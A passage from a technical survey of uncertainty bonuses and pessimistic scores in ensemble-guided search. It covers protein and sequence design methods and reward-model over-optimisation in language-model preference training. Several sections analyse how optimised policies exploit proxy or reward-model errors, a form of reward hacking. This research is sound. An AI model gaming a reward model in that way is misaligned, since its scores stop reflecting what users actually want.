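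Policies trained on different proxies tend to produce different sequences, so this arrangement gives some variety without extra effort. The final selection can still include near-duplicates, which Feng and colleagues name as a limitation.

They also compare the upper-confidence score with the plain mean of the same kind of ensemble, the control missing from the GFlowNet experiments. The synthetic task was to find 20-character strings that alternate between two letters from an alphabet of 20. The table shows the best score found with each way of proposing candidates. The first three rows come from earlier work.

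| Source of candidates | Chosen by mean | Chosen by upper-confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Single mutations | 13.67 | 15.33 |
| Evolutionary search | 15.00 | 16.67 |
| Policy trained to edit strings | 16.33 | 16.67 |
| MetaRLBO | 17.00 | 18.00 |

The bonus helped in all four cases, although the differences come from one artificial task and are reported without measures of spread. The type of proxy mattered more than the bonus. With the upper-confidence score, MetaRLBO reached 18 using convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in a sequence, and 15 using plain feedforward networks.

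Feng and colleagues also tested calibration on sequences that the search had chosen. They trained each type of ensemble on the peptides selected in the first n rounds, then checked its intervals on those selected in round n + 1. The convolutional ensemble was better calibrated than the alternatives in the vast majority of rounds.

### Exploiting the frozen bonus

Between batches, the generator can query the frozen score far more often than the laboratory can test sequences. With Jain and colleagues' peptide settings, the generator produces about 160,000 sequences in each training round, and the oracle tests 1,000. For GFP, the figures are 320,000 and 128. Any sequence whose score is too high, because of either μ or σ, can attract the generator throughout that round.

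The bonus can also be exploited, because one member's error can increase it. Suppose K members agree about a sequence, except that one scores it higher by g. The mean rises by g/K, and the disagreement σ rises from zero to g√(K − 1)/K. With five members and κ = 1, the mean adds 0.2g to the score and the bonus adds 0.4g, so two-thirds of the increase comes from the bonus.

An underestimate can also raise the score. If one of five members scores a sequence g lower than the other four do, the mean falls by 0.2g and the bonus rises by 0.4κg. When κ is above 0.5, the generator raises the score by finding sequences that one network wrongly rates far below the others. At κ = 0.1, the value Jain and colleagues used, such an error lowers the score, so most exploitation has to come from errors that raise the mean.

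If the oracle tests sequences that exploit a proxy error, retraining can correct the error, but these tests use up part of a batch, and the generator may find a different error in the next round. MetaRLBO limits the problem somewhat because its policies never train on the bonus, which is used only to select sequences from a pool of 2,048. Subtracting the ensemble's disagreement from the score removes the reward for generating sequences on which the models disagree. *Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026) applies this approach to gene design with an ensemble of ten models.

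An unrestricted generator can still perform poorly after repeated rounds of measurement. *ProSpero* (Kmicikiewicz, Fortuin and Szczurek, 2025) compared GFlowNet active learning with ten other methods on eight protein tasks. Every method had ten rounds of 128 sequences and used an ensemble of three convolutional networks. The GFlowNet's best sequence scored far below those of the leading methods on all eight tasks. On the outer shell of a virus used to deliver DNA into cells, it scored 0.000, while the best method scored 0.720. On GFP, the scores were 2.004 and 3.617. Adding δ-Conservative Search, which limits how far the generator strays from measured sequences, raised the GFlowNet's scores on these two tasks to 0.686 and 3.589.

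A likely reason is that almost no distant protein sequences work. Testing 128 of them trains the proxy to predict poor results in those regions but gives little indication of where to look instead. The peptide task was easier in this respect because its sequences were much shorter, its batches were larger and it started with thousands of labelled examples.

ProSpero, the strongest method in the comparison, also uses an upper-confidence score, but it changes only selected positions in the best sequence so far and replaces each amino acid with one of the same charge class. The team tested this design by replacing the proxy with noisy versions of the oracle. Under very heavy noise, guidance from the proxy slightly worsened the results, and the charge restriction probably accounted for most of the remaining advantage. A bonus can therefore be useful in a search that has other protections against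 bad sequences, but these results do not show how much it contributes.

### Benchmarks against choosing by the mean

Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, tested seven uncertainty methods on eight splits of three protein datasets. Ensembles of five convolutional networks were often among the most accurate models but also among the worst calibrated. Where the test sequences differed most from the training data, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was near zero for most methods. In world models, too, ensemble disagreement stopped tracking error away from the training data.

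They then simulated a search for the 100 best sequences in each dataset, starting from a random tenth of the training data. Choosing by the upper-confidence score with κ = 1 usually did about as well as choosing by the mean, and no uncertainty-based rule did better. In one case, with a single network that estimates its own uncertainty, the upper-confidence score did worse than random choice. Thompson sampling typically did better than random choice but worse than choosing by the mean.

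Greenman and colleagues suggest that either the uncertainty estimates were too poor to help or the tasks were too easy to need exploration. The second explanation is plausible because the search began with hundreds or thousands of random measurements and chose only from sequences in an existing dataset. Under those conditions, the model is unlikely to keep severely underestimating many good sequences. The alternating-string task, where the bonus did help, began without prior knowledge and had an enormous number of possible strings. The two results are compatible, but only Greenman and colleagues used real protein measurements.

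Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, simulated smaller experiments with two datasets that cover nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions. Each run began with 96 random variants and added four batches of 96. Ensembles of neural networks were the best calibrated of the four types of model. This differs from Greenman and colleagues' result, so calibration depends heavily on the data and the test. Better calibration did not reliably lead to a better search in either study. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, one of the worst-calibrated models gave the best results with one way of encoding the sequences.

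### A laboratory campaign

Yang and colleagues then used the approach on a real enzyme. They aimed to make the *cis* form of a chemical product while avoiding the *trans* form, which has the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement. They chose five positions in the enzyme that were likely to interact, which gave 3.2 million possible variants. Changing one position at a time produced no significant improvement, and combining the best single changes also failed.

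The team tested 216 random variants, trained five networks, each on a different 90% sample of the results, and used Thompson sampling to choose 90 new variants. Nearly a third of these beat the best variant in the random set. After retraining the networks, the team chose and tested another 90. The yield of the desired form rose from 12% with the original enzyme to 93% with the best variant. The team had tested only about 0.01% of the possible variants.

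This design needs no trained generator because a computer can score all 3.2 million variants directly. The search can still select variants that score well because of proxy errors, but it cannot change the sequence outside the five chosen positions. The initial test variants were also chosen at random, which gave the proxies training examples from across the design space.

The campaign shows that an ensemble can guide a successful search with few measurements. It had no parallel arm that chose variants by mean prediction, so it cannot show whether disagreement between the networks contributed to the result. Greenman and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier laboratory successes with uncertainty-based selection.

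## Keeping the search near the data while adding a bonus

The GFlowNet's poor results on long proteins point to a general problem with upper-confidence bonuses. In a large design space, most inputs are far from every measurement, and σ is usually largest there. Most of those inputs are also useless, since a random string of amino acids rarely makes a working protein. A bonus alone therefore sends the search towards inputs with little chance of success. Several methods keep the bonus but limit how far the search can move from inputs that resemble the data.

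### Why distant inputs get the highest scores

For a Gaussian process, an input with no similarity to any measured one has the largest possible σ, and its μ is the overall average. Suppose σ is 1 at such inputs, κ is 2, and the best measured value is 1 above the average. Every distant input then has an upper-confidence score 2 above the average and ranks ahead of the best measured input. Measuring a distant input reduces σ only for inputs similar to it, so other distant inputs keep their high scores. In a neural ensemble, σ can keep growing with distance, as it did for the three curves fitted near f(x) = 2x − x².

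Most inputs in a large space are far from any given input. Even among the 65,536 DNA sequences of TF-Bind-8, 89% differ from any given sequence in at least five of the eight positions. In a cube with 102 dimensions, all but 0.002% of the volume has at least one coordinate within 5% of either end of its range. Yun, Om and colleagues (2025) warn in *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* that directly maximising the upper-confidence score in high-dimensional spaces can explore the boundary too much.

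Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, tested how accurate a proxy is away from its data. They made a harder version of TF-Bind-8 by taking 1,024 starting sequences from the neighbourhood of one higher-scoring sequence and setting every score below 0.3 to zero. Every sequence in TF-Bind-8 has a measured score, so they could compare the proxy with the true scores everywhere. The proxy was accurate on its starting data, but its correlation with the true scores fell significantly as sequences got further from that data.

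### Rewriting part of a known sequence

Kim and colleagues' remedy, δ-Conservative Search, changes only part of a sequence that the oracle has already measured. It fits into the batch loop described earlier and produces each new sequence in three steps:

1. Pick a measured sequence, favouring those with high scores. Among 10,000 sequences, the best is about 11 times as likely to be picked as the one ranked 1,000th.
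2. Mask each position with probability δ.
3. Let the policy fill the masked positions from left to right, leaving the others unchanged.

The policy trains on these sequences and an equal number of measured ones. The same three steps produce the batch for the oracle. With δ = 1, the policy generates the whole sequence, as in the original GFlowNet method.

The masking probability depends on the ensemble's disagreement about the measured sequence:

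δ(x) = δ_const − λσ(x), with negative values set to zero.

The method therefore uses disagreement among the proxies in two opposite ways. The reward includes κσ for the new sequence, which encourages the policy to generate sequences the proxies disagree about, but disagreement about the measured sequence reduces the number of positions the policy may change.

The second effect is usually small. Kim and colleagues choose λ so that λσ averages about 1/L for a sequence of length L, so about one fewer position is masked. For RNA sequences of 14 letters, δ_const = 0.5 would mask seven positions, and the initial disagreement σ lowers that number by between a third and five-sixths of a position. Masking stops altogether only when σ reaches 0.1, roughly ten times its initial average.

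The table compares this method with the unconstrained GFlowNet after ten rounds of 128 sequences. Each pair lists the unconstrained result first. Diversity is the average distance between the best 128 sequences, and novelty is their distance from the starting data.

| Task | Mean score of best 128 | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-A | 0.849 → 0.947 | 6.98 → 6.44 | 7.40 → 7.41 |
| RNA-B | 0.870 → 0.934 | 6.60 → 5.64 | 7.67 → 7.66 |
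| RNA-C | 0.786 → 0.983 | 7.07 → 6.49 | 6.66 → 6.49 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | 0.947 → 0.972 | 3.16 → 1.28 | 2.41 → 2.24 |
| GFP | 3.508 → 3.569 | 60.3 → 46.3 | 20.8 → 17.5 |
| AAV (virus shell) | 0.513 → 0.665 | 4.04 → 11.30 | 1.97 → 10.23 |

The scores rose by more than two combined standard deviations on all six tasks. Diversity fell on five tasks, most sharply on TF-Bind-8, and novelty changed little on the RNA tasks.

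On AAV, the constraint increased novelty fivefold. Novelty is measured only on the best 128 sequences, so an unconstrained search may propose very unusual sequences and still produce little useful novelty. The unconstrained search's best 128 had a median score of 0.509, just above the starting data's maximum of 0.500, and were on average about two changes from the starting data.

Part of each gain may come from a better proxy, because the unconstrained GFlowNet kept its original proxy network, while the constrained version used an ensemble of three convolutional networks on most tasks. A test on two harder versions of GFP gives more direct evidence, since it varies δ within the constrained method. Smaller steps worked better there, even though the starting sequences have low scores and are far from the best ones. With δ = 0.05, which masks about 12 positions, the median score of the best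 128 sequences was 0.57 on the medium version and 0.60 on the hard one. With δ = 0.01, which masks about two, the medians were 1.06 and 0.86. The unconstrained GFlowNet reached 0.21 and 0.09.

The positions the search can change also matter. An earlier method, local search GFlowNets, rewrites only the end of each sequence. Kim and colleagues set it to change as many positions as their own method, which can change any position, and started both from 1,000 AAV sequences. Their method reached a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.493 for local search GFlowNets. The best score without a constraint was 0.560, so constraining the search to the wrong positions can give worse results than not constraining it.

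Most of the benefit seems to come from masking rather than from adjusting δ to the disagreement. Masking with a constant δ already improved on the unconstrained GFlowNet on the hard version of TF-Bind-8. Adjusting δ raised scores further in most cases on that task and consistently on RNA.

### Trust regions and disagreement thresholds

Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes GP-UCB, has an older way to limit the search, called a trust region. This is a small box around the best input found so far, and the optimiser considers only inputs inside it. TuRBO, a widely used version from 2019, enlarges the box after a run of improvements and shrinks it after a run of failures. The size of the box therefore depends on oracle results and doesn't require σ to be accurate.

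In Kim and colleagues' experiments, TuRBO beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the three RNA tasks, with mean scores of 0.63 to 0.72 compared with about 0.52. It also did better on GFP but worse on TF-Bind-8, where it scored 0.725 against 0.815. On AAV, neither method improved on the average of the best 128 sequences in the starting data. These results are only a rough guide to the effect of trust regions, because the two methods also generate candidates differently and the team had to convert TuRBO's continuous outputs into letters.

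DbAS and CbAS allow a closer comparison because they use the same type of generator. They differ mainly in that CbAS gives more weight to sequences that resemble the original data. Their mean scores differed by no more than 0.004 on any of the six tasks. Both did poorly, which suggests that staying near the data doesn't much help a search that already makes little progress.

A simpler rule is not to use the proxy wherever σ(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The optimiser can still add a bonus of up to κτ to the remaining inputs. The choice of threshold matters a lot in the earlier example with four candidates, where κ was 1 and disagreement was 0.016 for A, 0.227 for B, 0.187 for C and 0.008 for D.

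| Threshold τ | Candidates excluded | Order of measurements | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | B, D, C | C (0.90) |
| 0.2 | B | D, C | C (0.90) |
| 0.1 | B, C | D, A | A (0.70) |

A threshold of 0.2 avoids a wasted measurement, but lowering it to 0.1 also excludes the best candidate. No useful threshold excludes D, because the ensemble members all make the same mistake about it.

The rule requires σ to have a meaningful scale away from the data. In the robot world model described earlier, σ understated the error by a factor that grew with the length of the forecast. A threshold chosen from short forecasts would therefore allow longer ones with far larger errors than intended. The team also has to recompute σ after each round of measurements so that the optimiser can move into areas where new data have made the proxy more reliable.

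### Sampling from a density instead of maximising a score

A threshold treats an input just below it very differently from one just above it. DiBO, the method developed by Yun and colleagues, imposes a gradual limit instead. It trains a diffusion model on the measured inputs. Such a model generates samples by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps, and here it supplies a probability density p_data(x) that is high near the data. DiBO then looks for the distribution p that maximises

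(average of μ(x) + κσ(x) under p) − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p_data).

The solution is

p(x) ∝ p_data(x) × exp(β(μ(x) + κσ(x))).

This follows because the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between p and the solution, so the objective is largest when p equals the solution. A larger β weakens the constraint here, which is the opposite of its effect in the KL penalty for language models.

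The formula determines exactly how much higher an input's score must be to offset a lower density. If one input is a million times less probable than another under p_data, its score must be 13.8/β higher for it to be sampled equally often. With β = 10,000, the value used for one of the tasks below, that is only 0.0014. However, differences in density can be much larger in many dimensions. For a normal distribution with 102 independent dimensions, moving ten standard deviations from the centre in every dimension reduces the log density by 5,100, so the score would have to rise by 0.51 to compensate.

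Each round of DiBO works as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model and five proxies on the measured inputs, giving more weight to high scorers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the diffusion model until it samples from p(x).
3. Draw 100 times as many candidates as the batch needs and move each one uphill on p(x) for a few steps.
4. Send the candidates with the highest p(x) to the oracle, add the results to the dataset, and drop the lowest scorers if it has become too large.

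Because the diffusion model trains on new data in every round, the region near the data moves with the search.

Yun and colleagues tested bonuses of different sizes on HalfCheetah, a task of choosing 102 numbers that control a simulated running robot. The search began with 100 measured settings and could measure up to 2,000, in batches of 50. Their standard bonus has κ = 1, and larger values spread the search more widely. Even with the constraint in place, κ = 10 slowed convergence because the search spent too little effort on settings that already looked good.

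They also compared ways of estimating uncertainty on the same task. The search used measurements more efficiently with five proxies than with either Monte Carlo dropout or a single proxy without a bonus. As in the GFlowNet experiments, the comparison with a single proxy does not isolate the effect of the bonus. Both comparisons used one task and four random seeds.

On HalfCheetah and a 200-dimensional mathematical test function, the search stayed near known inputs when β was too small and often got stuck in a local optimum. When β was too large, the search relied too heavily on the proxy and explored too much, which also slowed convergence. Changing β does not alter the balance between μ and κσ, so this is a reasonably clean test of the constraint's strength. Sampling from the diffusion model without using the proxies' scores gave much worse results, so resembling good past inputs was not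 enough.

### Optimistic fine-tuning with two KL penalties

Many teams already have a diffusion model that has learned what plausible images, proteins or molecules look like from a large collection of them. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to limit an optimistic search. In each round, its method, SEIKO, samples from the current diffusion model, sends the samples to the oracle, retrains the proxy and then fine-tunes the diffusion model without further measurements.

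Let μᵢ(x) be the proxy's prediction in round i and gᵢ(x) its uncertainty bonus. The new model pᵢ maximises

(average of μᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x) under p) − α KL(p ‖ p_pre) − βᵢ KL(p ‖ pᵢ₋₁).

The α penalty keeps the model close to the original pretrained model, p_pre. The βᵢ penalty keeps it close to the model from the previous round. For their theoretical result, Uehara and colleagues set βᵢ = α(i − 1), so the second penalty is absent in the first round and grows afterwards. Their solution for each round can then be substituted into the next, which gives

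pᵢ(x) ∝ p_pre(x) × exp(A(x)/α),

where A(x) is the average of μ(x) + g(x) over rounds 1 to i. This has the same form as DiBO's distribution, except that the reference model never changes and the score is an average over rounds. If the proxy overestimates an input in round 4 only, the overestimate has a quarter of the weight it would have without the second penalty. But averaging also delays corrections. An overestimate from round 1 still has a weight of one quarter in round 4, even if the oracle exposed it in round 2.

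The regret guarantee measures the quality of a model p by

J(p) = (average of f(x) under p) − α KL(p ‖ p_pre).

Suppose that |μᵢ(x) − f(x)| ≤ gᵢ(x) for every plausible input in every round. Then, for any competing model q and K rounds,

J(q) − average of J(pᵢ) ≤ 2 × average of gᵢ(x),

where the average on the right covers all K rounds and the outputs of each round's model. This is the one-step bound from earlier with gᵢ in place of κσ. If f is a linear function of d known features, the right-hand side shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√K, so four times as many rounds would halve it.

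The constraint makes the assumption easier to meet, because the interval only has to hold for inputs that p_pre can produce. The benefit is limited in practice, because a diffusion model adds normally distributed noise as it generates and so, in principle, gives every output a nonzero probability. The size of α then determines how well the model avoids implausible outputs. A neural proxy also has no guaranteed interval, and the experiments ran for only four rounds.

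### SEIKO's experiments

Uehara and colleagues tested the method on GFP proteins with 2,000 measurements, on images with 15,360 and on molecules with 10,000. All three oracles were learned models. The image oracle predicted how attractive people would find a picture, and the molecule oracle predicted a score for how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. The table gives the average oracle score after a negligible KL penalty.

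| Method | Proteins | Images | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements in one batch, no bonus | 3.66 | 7.22 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on oracle scores | 3.63 | 6.13 | 0.76 |
| Four rounds, no bonus or previous-round penalty | 3.62 | 6.24 | 0.72 |
| SEIKO, linear bonus | 3.84 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap bonus | 3.87 | 7.77 | 0.88 |

The linear bonus applies the formula for a Bayesian linear head to the proxy's last layer. The bootstrap bonus uses the highest score from an ensemble of bootstrapped proxies. With four proxies and normally distributed scores, the highest score averages about one standard deviation above the mean, so the effect is similar to κ = 1.

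Both versions of SEIKO did best on all three tasks. The version without the bonus and the previous-round penalty did worse than a single batch of measurements on images and molecules, even though it could learn from its earlier measurements. This likely happened because the model moved too far after the first round and later measurements went to a narrow set of poor outputs. The experiment cannot show which of the two terms would have prevented this, because the team removed both at once.

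### Over-optimisation with both terms in place

A high score in that experiment did not guarantee a good image. In December 2025, Kang, Lee and colleagues repeated the image task in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* and also measured how well the images matched their prompts. They compared SEIKO with their own method, SQDF, using the same number of oracle measurements and the same two types of bonus.

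| Method | Attractiveness | Match to prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, linear bonus | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap bonus | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, linear bonus | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap bonus | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The figures for prompt matching come from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. SEIKO's images scored well for attractiveness but often no longer showed what the prompt asked for, and they looked much more alike. An uncertainty bonus and repeated measurements cannot correct this kind of failure, because they bring the proxy closer to the oracle, and here the oracle left out something that users want.

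SQDF also uses a KL penalty, so the large difference must come from how the training applies it or from other changes. SEIKO adjusts the model by tracing the score's effect back through all the noise-removing steps. SQDF adjusts one step at a time, using a fast auxiliary model to predict the finished image. SQDF also multiplies the score's influence by 0.9 for each further step from the finished image. At the noisiest of the 50 steps, the score has about 0.6% of the influence it has at the last one, while the KL penalty keeps its full strength, so the early steps stay close to the original model.

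Kang and colleagues tested this discount in a separate experiment in which the training score was available without measurements. Without the discount, the attractiveness score eventually rose higher, but prompt matching and diversity dropped significantly. SQDF also stores and reuses earlier images, and removing that store slightly reduced diversity. A KL term in the objective therefore does not guarantee protection against over-optimisation, because its effect depends on which parts of the generation process it constrains.

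### The cost in novelty

All these methods keep some good inputs out of reach, but some restrictions loosen as measurements accumulate.

| Method | What limits the search | How the limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| δ-Conservative Search | Positions changed in a measured sequence | Good new sequences become starting points |
| Trust region | Distance from the best input | The box moves and changes size |
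| Disagreement threshold | The largest σ allowed | Nearby measurements reduce σ |
| DiBO | Density of the measured data | The density model trains on new data |
| SEIKO | Distance from the pretrained and previous models | The pretrained reference stays fixed |

Small steps can add up to a large distance. On GFP, δ-Conservative Search masked about 12 positions at a time, yet the best sequences differed from the starting data by an average of 17.5 changes. The search can miss a good sequence if every short path to it passes through sequences that don't work. DiBO has a similar weakness, and by discarding low-scoring points it may also lose information about regions it left early.

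SEIKO's fixed reference is the most lasting restriction. It suits image generation, where users want pictures that still look natural, but it is less suitable for finding a protein unlike any in the pretraining data, because the α penalty does not weaken as the team collects more successful measurements.

### Separating the bonus from the constraint

The experiments provide better evidence for the constraint than for the bonus. Kim and colleagues varied δ while keeping the bonus in the reward, Yun and colleagues varied β while keeping κ fixed, and both found that too weak a constraint harms the search. The closest equivalent for the bonus is the test of κ on HalfCheetah. It shows that κ = 10 is too large, but not how much a moderate bonus helps compared with using only the mean of the same five proxies. SEIKO's simplified version removes both terms, and the comparison with SQDF keeps the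 same bonuses throughout, so neither isolates the effect of the bonus.

To separate the two effects, a study would need to run four searches with the same ensemble, generator and measurement budget: with only the bonus, with only the constraint, with both, and with neither. If a bonus is useful mainly when the search stays near plausible inputs, adding it should improve the constrained search more than the unconstrained one. None of these studies reports that comparison.

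## Subtracting disagreement when no new labels will come

In standard preference training, no later label will correct a reward model that overrates some kind of answer. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions and their results, has the same problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a bonus is counterproductive there because the policy would confidently choose actions with little support in the data, and then fail in use. The usual response is to subtract the disagreement instead of adding it as a bonus.

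### The pessimism inequality

Let L(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x) be the lower-confidence score, x̂ the input that maximises it, and x* the input with the highest true value. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) splits the loss from choosing x̂ into three parts:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − L(x*)] + [L(x*) − L(x̂)] + [L(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The middle part cannot be positive, because x̂ has the highest L. Now suppose, as for the bonus, that |μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ κσ(x) for every input. L then never exceeds f, so the last part cannot be positive either. That leaves f(x*) − L(x*), and since f(x*) is at most μ(x*) + κσ(x*),

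f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ 2κσ(x*).

With the upper-confidence score, the bound depended on σ at the chosen input, which the oracle could reduce by measuring that input. Here the bound depends on σ at the best input, which the optimiser cannot reduce without new labels. But the bound does not depend on σ at any other input, so large errors elsewhere do no harm if σ is large enough to cover them.

The proof does not depend on x* being the best input, so f(x̂) ≥ f(x) − 2κσ(x) for any x. The chosen answer is therefore at worst slightly worse than any answer that the data cover well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with guarantees that require good coverage of every option. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved that no method can guarantee much more from the same data for a class of linear problems.

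Suppose a dataset has 100 noisy measurements of option A, which is worth 0.7, and one measurement of each of 1,000 other options, all worth 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1 for A's average and 1 for each of the others. The highest of the 1,000 single measurements is 3.24 on average, so choosing the option with the highest mean almost always selects a worthless one. If A's average equals its true value, subtracting three standard errors from every estimate selects A about 71% of the time, and subtracting four selects it more than 99% of the time.

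A neural ensemble does not guarantee the required interval, as with the bonus. Language models also have a coverage problem, because the training comparisons usually contain answers from the reference policy. As a result, σ may be large for an answer much better than that policy normally writes.

### Three ways to penalise disagreement

Coste and colleagues compared the plain mean with two conservative scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the minimum of the members' scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses μ − λσ², which subtracts the variance, whereas the lower-confidence score subtracts the standard deviation. Suppose five reward models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1:

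| Rule | Score | Score if every member's output is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.60 | 26 |
| Lower-confidence, κ = 0.5 | 2.20 | 22 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.28 | −6 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 10 |

Scaling the outputs by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, which pushes the penalised score below every member's score. A value of λ that suits one ensemble may therefore be far too large for another. A variance penalty is also smaller than a standard-deviation penalty when disagreement is small, and larger when disagreement is large.

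Taking the minimum of the members' scores requires no coefficient, but it penalizes disagreement more as the ensemble grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula,

−β log(average of exp(−rₖ/β)),

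where rₖ is member k's score. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. For normally distributed scores it gives μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Reversing both minus signs in the formula turns the penalty into a bonus.

The paper proposes using the policy's KL coefficient as β, so λ needs no tuning. With Coste and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value they used for best-of-n sampling. The answer above would score −29.4 under the variance penalty and 1.02 under the full formula. The paper notes that the variance form is too pessimistic at small β, but recommends it as the default because small ensembles estimate the finer details of a distribution poorly.

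### The main test on language models

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with public models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. In the noisy version, the team reversed 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters.

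For best-of-n sampling, the team increased n to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, with or without label noise, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. All three rules still ended above the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty prevented it without notably lowering the gold score, and a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1. The team extended the noisy runs with a coefficient of 0.01 from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold scores remained stable.

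The variance among members helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Comparing a conservative ensemble with a single model combines the benefit of averaging with the benefit of pessimism. The final policies' win rates against single-model policies separate the two. These results all use noisy labels:

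| Optimiser | Reward-model size | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the gain. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds seven or eight percentage points to the win rate, although that rate varies by three or four points depending on which single model is the opponent. The penalty seems to matter more when the optimiser can move further from the reference policy.

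The results were not very sensitive to the settings. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, though ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Held-out loss did not predict which single reward model the optimiser would exploit. Optimising against the model with the highest loss caused no over-optimisation, while optimising against some models with lower losses did.

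The label noise in this experiment probably favours ensembles. Reversing labels at random creates errors that models with different seeds may fit differently, which makes them disagree. A bias that annotators share would not produce this disagreement, and ensembles that faced such errors in "Helping or Herding?" did not prevent over-optimisation.

Afrin and Shihab also found little difference between the rules in their maths test. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 of the 120 problems, and the mean did so for 12. The test is too small to rule out a useful difference.

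### Cheaper penalties

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, tested the lower-confidence score with ensembles of three reward models that shared most of their parameters. The ensembles beat a single reward model, but the lower-confidence score did only about as well as the ensemble's mean score. Their best-of-n runs stopped at n = 200, or 4.3 nats, where there may have been little over-optimisation to prevent.

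Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced the ensemble with a formula. If e is the vector of final-layer features for an answer, its uncertainty is

b √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M sums eeᵀ over all answers in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the width of the interval. This resembles the Bayesian linear head described earlier, but M uses single answers instead of differences between paired answers. The cost is small because M⁻¹ stays fixed during policy training.

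During reinforcement learning, this uncertainty rose with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three smaller reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not help. The formula used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and the ensemble used 3-billion-parameter ones, so the two methods were compared at similar memory use rather than equal model size.

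Their training method, AdvPO, is also less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer. Suppose the only uncertainty is how much people value formality, and a policy writes equal numbers of formal and casual answers. The error is w for a formal answer and −w for a casual one, where w is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Penalising each answer separately subtracts 1 from every score, which assumes that people dislike both formal and casual answers. But w has only one true value, and whatever it is, the policy's errors average to zero.

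AdvPO therefore uses the single reward function within the interval that is worst for the policy as a whole. Its penalty is b √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of a set of acceptable reference answers. The penalty applies only when the policy shifts its average in a direction that the data leave uncertain. The weakness is that the policy could exploit opposite errors on different prompts without changing its average.

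Human labellers and GPT-4 together judged the results. Against a policy trained with an ensemble penalty, AdvPO won 77% of comparisons and lost 20% on summaries, and won 43% and lost 30.5% on assistant dialogues. The reference answers account for much of the advantage on summaries. AdvPO won 75% and lost 18% against ordinary reinforcement learning, but won 55% and lost 39% when the ordinary method also used the reference answers.

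Pessimism also works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy directly from comparisons, with β log(π/π_ref) as the implied reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such policies, centres their implied rewards for each prompt and uses the minimum.

### Pessimism when choosing an answer

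A penalty can also be applied after training, when a system picks one of several answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) reversed a method for encouraging exploration. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's errors are larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from the reward. The method uses no ensemble and needs no new preference labels.

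They tested it with up to 512 answers per question on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a broader set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the peak accuracy, then the accuracy with 512 answers.

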